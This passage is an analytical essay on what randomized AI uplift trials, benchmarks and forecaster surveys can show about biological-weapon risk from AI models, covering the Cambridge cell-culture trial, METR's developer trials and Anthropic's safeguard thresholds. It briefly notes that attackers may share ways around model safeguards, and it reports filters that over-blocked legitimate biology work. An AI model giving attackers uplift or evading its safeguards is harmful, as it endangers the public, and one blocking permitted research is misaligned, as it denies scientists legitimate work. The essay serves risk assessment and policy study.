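In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie developed a method for checking those conditions. A good trial shows that a policy worked somewhere. To conclude that it will work here, they argue, we also need evidence that the policy can play the same causal role here as it did there, and that the necessary support factors are present here.

*Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) illustrates a causal role with a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The program taught mothers about nutrition and supplied extra food for their children, and malnutrition fell. The World Bank funded a similar program in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the program as in those without it, although caregivers in the program areas knew more about nutrition.

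Programs in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh both supplied food and taught mothers about nutrition, but these actions had different causal roles in the two places. In Tamil Nadu, the supplied food added to what children ate, but in Bangladesh it often only replaced the child's usual share, which the family gave to someone else. Teaching mothers also did less good where men did the shopping or a mother-in-law ran the kitchen. The two places shared a more abstract principle, that children do better if they eat more and if the person who controls their food knows what they need.

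Cartwright calls the local conditions that a policy needs its support factors, and compares them to the ingredients of a pancake. A cook who leaves out the eggs gets no pancake, rather than three-quarters of one. In her account, small classes also needed good teachers and suitable rooms.

She writes the underlying relationship as

*Y = a + bX + W*

In an uplift trial, *Y* is a person's result, and *X* is 1 with AI access and 0 without it. *W* covers other causes that add to the result, and *a* is a starting level. The gain from AI, *b*, varies from person to person because it depends on their support factors. A trial estimates only the average of *b* among its participants.

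Suppose AI raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points for people who have the right equipment, enough time and enough manual skill, and does nothing for anyone else. If a trial gives every recruit the equipment and time, and 20% have the skill, the average gain is 0.2 × 50 = 10 points. In another population, the same AI helps in the same way and 20% of people have the skill, but only half have the equipment and half have the time. If these three factors are independent, 5% of people have all three, and the average gain is 2.5 points.

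The pancake comparison is too strict for some policies, including Cartwright's own example, because a missing support factor may reduce an effect without removing it. Jepsen and Rivkin's estimates imply that pupils with inexperienced teachers still did better in small classes than they would have in large classes with the same teachers.

The method also has no fixed procedure. Cartwright concedes that a well-run trial usually gives more certain answers than an expert's model of a particular place, and that she doesn't know how good modelers arrive at their judgments. She defends modeling on the grounds that the trial's more certain answer is to the wrong question. Joyce and Cartwright argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* that researchers should put more effort into predicting local results directly. That seems right when the missing conditions are visible in advance,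 as California's teacher shortage probably was. It is less helpful when nobody knows what to look for. The reason for the Leuven result, for example, is still uncertain even with several later trials to compare.

### From AI advice to successful work

Suppose someone claims that AI would help a novice do cell culture alone and in secret as much as it seemed to help the Cambridge participants, by about 13 percentage points.

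Participants in Cambridge couldn't ask anyone for help, so the AI could act as a teacher. It could play the same causal role for an isolated novice, but a novice with an experienced friend would need it less. The table lists what else must be in place for a novice to use its advice successfully.

| What must be in place | Cambridge trial | Novice working in secret |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers the question | Yes, without safety classifiers | Depends on the model and its safeguards |
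| The advice is correct and fits the equipment | Often not | Harder with improvised equipment, easier with newer models |
| The user can recognize bad advice | Probably rare among novices | Probably rare, but may improve with practice |
| The user can carry out the advice by hand | Some could, many could not | Similar, unless someone helps |
| Materials and equipment are available | Supplied | The novice must obtain them unnoticed |
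| There is time to fail and try again | 39 four-hour sessions | Possibly months |
| Success at this task is useful by itself | Yes, participants did each task separately | No, the other steps must succeed too |

The claim needs evidence for every row, but the trial provides it for only some. Staff supplied the materials, for example, so the trial can't show how often a lack of materials would make the AI's advice useless.

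In Cartwright's account, several different sets of support factors can each be enough to produce the effect. Someone who lacks manual skill, for example, could work with a person who has it. A missing factor therefore rules out uplift only if the attacker can't obtain or replace it. The list of support factors may also be incomplete. Before the Leuven result failed to repeat, nobody would have thought to include the amount of sugar in a patient's drip.

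### Where the comparison with misuse breaks down

Attackers can choose a treatment because it suits their circumstances, whereas patients and pupils don't. Cartwright advises policymakers to look for the mix of support factors in which a policy does the most good, rather than copy the mix in a trial. Attackers also have reason to look for the conditions in which AI helps them most. In the invented example above, the average gain was 10 points in the trial and 2.5 in the other population, but an attacker who first secured the equipment, time and skill would gain 50 points.

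Attackers can also choose among methods. Suppose AI helps greatly with one of ten methods and not at all with the rest. Researchers who test one method at random have a 90% chance of finding no uplift, while attackers who know which method to pick would get the full benefit. Attackers may not know, and failed attempts cost money and risk discovery, so their gain probably lies between the average across the ten methods and the maximum. If a developer blocks one method, attackers can try another method or another company's model. None of the four cases involved anything like this, although the Kenyan union's campaign shows that people affected by a policy can change its results by reacting to it.

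The other major difference is that researchers can't follow up the outcomes. Hospitals abandoned tight blood-sugar control because NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients, found that it raised the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. Nobody can randomly assign attackers to AI access, and real attempts are rare and often hidden. The database of biological plots described earlier lists only 89, so even a large change in the success rate could go unnoticed for years. A developer that relied on a misleading uplift trial might never discover its mistake, or might discover it only after a successful attack.

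The likely direction of error also differs. In the four cases, officials acted on impressive benefits, whereas the Cambridge trial's main result was not significant. The more dangerous mistake would therefore be to assume that the effect is small everywhere because it was small there. The sepsis trials are the closest parallel, because a protocol that added nothing to good modern care might still save lives where care is worse. Likewise, AI might add little for recruits with a well-stocked laboratory and weeks to practice, but more for someone with no other source of help.

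Scale would also affect AI misuse differently. Attackers don't compete for a limited supply of good teachers. But when millions of people can use a model, some may share ways around its safeguards, and the company can learn from their attempts and block them. A trial with 153 volunteers in a closed laboratory can't measure either effect.

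## How long does a result last as AI models change?

Hospitals used much the same insulin in 2009 as in 2001, so NICE-SUGAR could test the treatment that the Leuven trial had made popular. AI models change much faster. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it six months later. Righetti notes in a post for METR that companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

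Reweighting can't correct for such changes, because nobody in a 2025 trial could have used a model released in 2026. Positivity therefore fails completely for later models, and any conclusion about them needs evidence from outside the trial.

### What changes after a trial ends

Uplift can grow even without a new model, as people learn to use an existing one and build tools around it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes one example, the shift from models that could explain how to use specialized biological design software to AI agents that can increasingly run some of it themselves. A trial in which people type questions into a chatbot doesn't measure what these agents add.

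The control group also becomes less realistic over time. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. In effect, the control group used the internet of a few years earlier, and fewer people, including attackers, now use the internet that way.

Suppose 7% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 10% with last year's model and 15% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points over the internet alone, but 5 points over last year's model, which people already have. A government that wants to know how much AI has added to the threat needs the 8-point figure, while a developer deciding whether to release the new model may care more about the 5-point figure. When few people used chatbots, the two figures would have been nearly the same.

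The success rates in the Cambridge control group should last longest because they don't depend on any AI model. Righetti considers this novice baseline one of the two main reasons the trial is informative. A finding of large uplift also lasts fairly well, because people can still use the old model after a newer one comes out, unless the developer withdraws it or adds safeguards. A finding of little uplift goes out of date fastest, since a single better model can overturn it.

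### Why people with AI failed at cloning

The best evidence on whether the Cambridge result is out of date comes from the participants' laboratory notebooks and chatbot conversations. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, used these records to find where the AI group went wrong in the cloning task. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

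In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, or 21% of the 56, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives that merely included the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
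|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination of materials | 27 |
| Used a right combination but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. This weakens the trial's evidence for a gap between knowing and doing, because many people who asked for the right materials evidently didn't know which ones were right.

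The 41% probably overestimates how well the others would have done with a correct plan. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe the figure as an upper estimate. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%. Counting only the last attempt could exaggerate the number of planning errors, because someone might have started with the right plan, failed at the laboratory work, and then switched to a wrong one.

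Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in earlier models. The 2026 models also handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did, which could especially help novices.

These findings show that one cause of failure has weakened, but they don't measure uplift from 2026 models, because no new participants used those models in a laboratory. A rough calculation shows how uncertain that uplift is. Suppose a newer model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials. If the 31 who had gone wrong then succeeded as often as the other 29, about 25 of the 77 participants would have completed the task, or 32%. The control group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would be about 1.8. If those 31 succeeded only half as often, the rate would be 24% and the ratio about 1.3.

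Neither figure is an upper limit, because a better model might also help people start the task or correct their technique. Cloning was only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. Few people completed virus production either, and better advice about cloning would not help with that.

Parry and colleagues told forecasters the 2025 result and asked them to predict what would happen if the trial were repeated with newer models. The forecasters expected slow change, with a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis. They had also greatly overestimated success in the original trial, so they may have overcorrected. Reliably distinguishing 11% from the control group's 6.6% would take about 650 people in each group, so a repeat the size of the original trial would be too small.

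### METR's trials of software developers

Nobody has yet repeated a laboratory uplift trial with newer models, but METR has repeated a trial of AI coding tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The trial found that AI increased their time by 19%.

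METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) published the results the following February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows only about 2% of the time. That figure treats the two estimates as independent, although the same ten people contributed to both. The gap also doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the developers had gained practice and were working on different tasks.

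METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, since the trial required them to do about half of their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

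Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed by 10% on seven of them and by 80% on the other three. The true average saving is 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully they randomize.

An outside analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), provides some support for this explanation. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So developers could partly predict where AI would help, and the tasks they held back were probably ones where it would have helped more than average. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup.

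Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long one task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI, and some were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use it.

Each of METR's possible redesigns has a trade-off. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, but would leave less time for learning. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. If METR chose the tasks itself, as researchers do in most misuse uplift trials, developers could not leave out the tasks where AI helps most, but they would no longer be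 doing their own work.

More recent estimates of AI's effect are larger, but they don't come from randomized trials. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR has reasons to doubt these figures. Its own staff, who knew that people had overestimated AI's benefits before, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The March 2025 figure is also close to what the developers in the first trial believed at about that time. They thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they had slowed down.

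METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the effect of coding agents from code output rather than people's opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculated that the agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

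The size of the effect on developers is therefore still uncertain, but a reader who relied on the 2025 trial a year later would probably have been wrong even about its direction. Misuse uplift trials could run into the same recruitment problem. It seems to have been small in Cambridge, since participants attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions and only four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI. But METR's first trial also recruited people willing to work without AI, and within about a year recruitment had become a serious problem. The heaviest AI users, who might have gained most from AI, may decline to join a future trial that asks novices to spend eight weeks without a chatbot. Novices who do join may have become worse at searching without AI, which would make uplift look larger.

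### Can benchmark scores carry a trial forward?

According to Righetti, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a laboratory trial. Benchmarks are much quicker, so he suggests validating them with trials and then relying on them for models released between trials. Medical researchers do something similar when they use a blood test in place of an outcome that takes longer to measure, such as survival.

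This works only if a model's score predicts how much the model improves people's success in the laboratory, so that two models with the same score provide about the same uplift. That relationship must stay the same as users gain practice and developers add new tools. Because newer models usually score higher, it must also hold for scores above those of any model in the trials.

One trial can't establish how uplift depends on a model's benchmark score because it provides only one data point. Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark and raises laboratory success by 5 percentage points. The three assumptions below all fit that result, but they lead to different predictions for a new model that scores 52%. If uplift is proportional to the score, the new model's uplift will be 6.5 points. If models provide no uplift until they score 35% and uplift then rises linearly, it will be 17 points. If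 manual skill is already the only remaining obstacle, it will still be 5 points.

A second trial would add another data point, but an imprecise one. Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core sequence had a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The difference between two such trials would have a margin of about 12 percentage points, enough to hide most plausible improvements. If the second trial took place in another laboratory, the difference could also be due to the site. Researchers can't get several data points from the Cambridge trial either, because participants switched freely between models.

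Hong and colleagues chose the models in that trial partly for their performance on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning, but the models still frequently gave participants wrong advice about cloning. One reason may be that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices ask vague questions. If newer models are better at understanding vague questions, uplift could rise faster than benchmark scores.

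The choice of benchmark can also change the answer. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its virology troubleshooting questions. The newer version scored 52%, higher than any of the experts who had taken the test. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents records from real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria, even though both were newer than GPT-5.5. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. *LabBench* has only 20 tasks, and its criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory decided, which may not always have been the best choice. Even so, a forecast of uplift based on the virology test could differ greatly from one based on *LabBench*.

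A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in 2025, so the test had little room left to show progress relative to experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. An average over easy and difficult tasks could therefore hide the most important improvements.

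Developers of newer benchmarks are trying to make them more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. But a realistic test of a model still leaves out the person using it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan cloning work but, according to its limitations section, does not directly measure whether they improve results at the bench.

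Benchmarks are more useful for warning that a trial is out of date than for estimating current uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues' approach is better for this than a general score because it tests newer models on the exact decisions that stopped people in a trial. If the models still make the same mistakes, the old result may still be a reasonable guide. Otherwise, researchers know which obstacle has shrunk, but they need new participants to find out how many people would now get past the remaining ones.

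### Comparing benchmarks with laboratory results

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far biosecurity tests of AI models fall short of estimating real-world risk. Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia have since received $3.4 million to study the question experimentally. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, they plan to recruit about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students in fields such as biology. The students will write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols using either a leading AI model or web search, assigned at random. Without knowing which group each protocol came from, the company Signature Science will score it and then try to carry it out with harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

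Most existing uplift trials grade only written plans, so researchers don't know whether the plans graders prefer also work better. If AI raises students' scores but their protocols succeed no more often, trials that rely on graders have probably overestimated useful uplift. If scores and success rates rise together, trials that grade written plans will become more credible as a quick substitute for laboratory trials.

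The project won't measure whether novices can do the work themselves, because the students have some training and professionals will carry out their protocols. An experienced technician might also make a vague protocol work when its author could not. If the students with AI all use one model, the project will again provide only one point on the graph of uplift against benchmark score. To get more points, researchers would have to assign students to several models with different scores.

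## What may a developer or government conclude from one trial?

The University of Virginia project has not yet reported results, and developers release new models every few months. Decisions about safeguards therefore have to rest on the trials that exist. People use those trials to support at least four different claims:

- AI can help some people with the task.
- AI does not help most attackers.
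- The model is below the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards.
- AI has raised the overall risk of an attack by a stated amount.

A developer or government can conclude from a sound positive result that AI helps some people at the trial's site, but a null result is not enough to conclude that AI doesn't help most attackers. Whether a trial can place a model below a threshold depends on how the developer defines the threshold. Estimating overall risk also requires quantities that uplift trials don't measure.

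### What a positive result establishes

AI access can't raise the average result unless at least one person gains from it, so a well-run trial with a clearly positive result shows that AI can help some people with that task. The study by Scale AI and SecureBio shows this for written biology questions. The claim that AI can help some people needs little further argument to extend beyond the trial, because it would be strange if only the participants could benefit.

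The result doesn't show who gained or whether the gain is enough to cause harm. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group, according to the company's February 2026 risk report. This is evidence that AI improved the plans, but every participant's plan still had critical failures, so the trial doesn't show that AI made any of them workable.

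### What a null result leaves open

An average effect of zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 people, five succeed only because AI helped them and five fail only because it misled them. The measured uplift would be zero. Something like this could have happened in Cambridge, where the models often gave wrong advice. An attacker who could recognize bad advice would benefit from the AI's help without being misled.

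Uplift can also be zero because people do well without AI. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in which everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The trial was tiny and its protocols were fairly basic, but Anthropic thought the result suggested that hands-on know-how is less of a barrier than many people believe. This kind of null result is more worrying than one in which everyone fails. A government that wants to know how great the danger is, and not only how much AI has added to it, should look at the control group's success rate as well as the uplift.

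The Cambridge trial shows how far a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose that an official beforehand thought it equally likely that AI doubled novices' odds of completing the core sequence and that it had no effect. The power calculation by Hong and colleagues implies about a 64% chance of missing a doubling. If AI had no effect, the chance of a nonsignificant result was about 95%. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower the official's probability of a doubling from 50% to

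*0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.*

The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence and lower the probability to about 30%, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI (four) than without it (five). The official should worry less than before, but can't dismiss the possibility of a doubling even for people like the Cambridge recruits.

Null results are better at ruling out large effects than small ones. The Cambridge interval excludes a gain as large as the 15 points that the median forecasts implied (from 12% to 27%). Anyone who supported a policy because they expected such an effect has good reason to reconsider.

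### From uplift to the number of successful attacks

The expected number of additional successes is the number of people who try, multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of success. In this invented example, AI adds the same number of successes in two very different groups:

| | People who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 |
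| Skilled people | 5 | 20% | 28% | 0.4 |

The risk ratio is 1.4 for both novices and skilled people, but a trial that recruits only novices can measure only the effect in the first row. It would probably miss even that effect, because reliably detecting an increase from 1% to 1.4% takes about 11,600 people in each arm. Detecting the increase among skilled people takes about 440 in each arm. A novice trial the size of the one in Cambridge would almost certainly find no statistically significant effect, even though AI would add 0.8 successes in total.

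Neither trial would measure how many people try. If there were 50 skilled attackers instead of five, AI would add four successes among them, but the trial results would be the same. AI might also change the number of attempts by making an attack seem more feasible. If it increased the number of novices who try from 100 to 150, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 2.1. Better performance by the original 100 would account for 0.4 of that increase, and the 50 additional novices would account for 0.7. An uplift trial can't detect a change in the number of attempts because the researchers decide who attempts the task.

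Evidence about attempts has to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence agencies or the monitoring of users behind Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

Anthropic has tried to estimate the probability of each step in one threat, a well-resourced program that develops a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 report puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful program leads to use of the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what we would expect from ten such actors.

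The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. An uplift trial could narrow the range for only one input, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Even if that chance were known exactly, the other two inputs would leave a 40-fold range. Mowshowitz also thinks some of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a finished weapon is used or escapes by accident.

He also raises an objection that applies to uplift trials generally. He is less concerned about ratios such as 1.42, the Cambridge estimate that Anthropic's report cites, than about AI enabling people to do things they could not reasonably have done without it. A ratio describes such a change badly. If nobody succeeds without AI and 2% succeed with it, the risk ratio is undefined. The risk difference is only 2 percentage points, but this might be the most important change if many people want to try.

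### How forecasters connected the trial to outbreak risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to reason from the Cambridge trial to the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents predicted the trial's result and estimated the probability that, in 2028, humans would cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Accidental releases counted as well as deliberate ones.

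All three groups of forecasters overestimated the AI group's completion rate, which was 5.2%. The median superforecaster predicted 16% and the median virologist 40%. The virologists also expected 30% of people to succeed with the internet alone, but only 6.6% did. The forecasting groups were small, so it is uncertain whether superforecasters are more accurate than virologists on this question.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change theirs and nine raised them. Among the 15 respondents who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

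The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. The change is small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

Parry and colleagues also asked about imaginary results from a repeat of the trial with newer models:

| Completion rate with AI | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
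|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% scenario, the control group's rate stayed at 5%, so AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, but the estimated risk only slightly more than doubled. Both increases in estimated risk are roughly what we would expect if about a third of the risk were proportional to novices' success and the rest did not depend on it. This is only one way to read the medians, since a group's medians need not match any one person's reasoning. Treating much of the risk as separate from novices' success would make sense, because laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people don't require a novice to learn cell culture.

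An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered a similar question about different evidence. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming AI had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but together they suggest that experts will revise their risk estimates considerably after either a benchmark or a trial.

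These numbers measure informed people's opinions about how the trial bears on the risk, but not whether it does. No one has observed how the frequency of outbreaks changes with novice success, and the respondents had to rely on their own beliefs about the number of attackers, their skills and their chance of being caught. Watching for an outbreak in 2028 won't show which estimate is right either, because a year without one has a probability of 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3% and 99.8% if it is 0.2%. The respondents' predictions of the trial's results could be checked, and most were too high.

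Such a survey is still useful to a government because people state how much a result would change their minds before they know the result. This makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss later. The answers also show that few respondents treated a null result for novices as evidence that the risk had vanished.

### Anthropic's decision in 2025

One trial can inform a release decision without settling it. In the trial of written acquisition plans, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic lists. Anthropic still activated its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. In its 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic calls the decision precautionary, because it could no longer rule out dangerous uplift.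 It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, whose users scored 1.70 times as high as the control group, under lighter safeguards.

The trial's uncertainty supports this decision. Anthropic reports the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error, the ratio could be from about 2 to 3, even before allowing for error in the control group's score. The threshold is inside this range, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below it. The corresponding range for Sonnet 4 is about 1.2 to 2.1, which is below the threshold.

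The score needed to cross a threshold stated as a ratio also depends on who takes part. The control group scored 25%, so a model had to raise the average score to 70% to reach a ratio of 2.8. If the company had recruited more knowledgeable people who scored 40% without AI, the AI group would have needed 112%, so no model could have crossed the threshold, however dangerous it was.

Averages can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one procedure that works. Anthropic's rule for a trial with PhD-level biologists was that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per procedure would rule out a higher level of danger. The average was 5.6, well above that threshold. But if failures occurred independently, an average of 1.8 would leave roughly one procedure in six with no critical failure. The share of such procedures is therefore a more relevant measure than the average.

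Anthropic did not repeat the acquisition trial for its later leading models. It used automated tests to judge whether a model was at least as capable as Opus 4, and gave it ASL-3 safeguards if so. These tests are a reasonable basis for keeping strong safeguards, because overestimating the danger does limited harm, but they would be much weaker support for removing them. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell from test results how much a model would help a real attacker over months of work, because it doesn't know attackers' characteristics, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and it has to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

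Other companies reasoned similarly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report appeared in February 2026, two weeks before the Cambridge result. That result doesn't rule out a meaningful effect on attackers, so the reason for those safeguards still holds.

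### The rules in force now

Anthropic has since moved away from numerical cut-offs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement them in time. A substantially different version took effect in February 2026. As of December 2, the company's policy page listed *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, as the current version.

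Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work now requires. The policy doesn't specify which tests determine whether a model has crossed either threshold, since Anthropic thinks it is too early to say. The policy also recommends that developers across the industry present a "strong argument" that their models won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

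No trial described so far can show by itself whether a model has crossed either threshold. The threshold for known weapons covers obtaining and using a weapon, while the trials test a written plan or a few laboratory tasks. For new weapons, the policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and suggests comparing it with a team limited to the best AI models of 2023. A trial whose control group has only the internet makes a different comparison.

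The flexible wording lets Anthropic consider all the evidence, including the reasons to doubt a particular trial, but it also makes the conclusion harder to check. The threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. In its August risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but concludes that they don't meet the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The new wording is more precise, and almost any good research tool might have met the old one. But a trial showing significant uplift for experts no longer implies that a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that developers may need to relax a rule when they have good evidence, but thinks they do so too easily, especially when a model is about to cross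 it.

Such a judgment can have little evidence behind it. MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for new weapons may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If one expert in five would find the model able to replace a specialist, three experts chosen at random would include no such expert about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

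GovAI writes that developers' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If a developer draws a poorly supported conclusion from a trial about whether a model has reached a threshold, the information regulators rely on could therefore be weaker too.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A falsely reassuring trial can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and a false alarm can lead it to restrict a harmless one. The first mistake can cost far more. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. A safeguard that costs society $1 billion a year is worth having if it lowers the annual probability of a disaster that large by about 0.007 percentage points. No trial could come close to ruling out a change that small.

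This doesn't justify every safeguard. For an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage, the smallest amount in the forecasters' question, the same safeguard would have to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points to be worth its cost. That is the entire fall in the respondents' median estimate after the Cambridge trial. Broad restrictions on biology could also cost far more than $1 billion if they delayed an important medicine. Anthropic writes that extending its filters to everything relevant to new weapons could seriously harm beneficial research, and it isn't sure this would pass a cost-benefit test.

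False alarms are already a visible problem. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them were false positives, but it continued to block risky areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Developers can also reduce false alarms by exempting people they have checked. By February 2026, Anthropic had let one large life sciences company use up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters.

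Developers tend to hear about false alarms quickly, because scientists complain when a model won't answer them. False reassurance can last much longer. RAND warns that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, and an error at Anthropic shows that this can happen even after a cautious decision. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters the company had introduced with Opus 4 did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low." A better trial would not have revealed the mistake, because the mistake had nothing to do with the size of the uplift.

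### Who has to prove what?

Because the possible errors have unequal consequences, it matters what a developer does when a trial is inconclusive. Suppose it wants strong safeguards for any model that raises novices' completion rate by 5 percentage points or more. The Cambridge interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. With this result, the developer must use the safeguards if its rule is to require them unless a trial rules out a 5-point gain, but not if its rule is to require them only when a trial demonstrates a gain.

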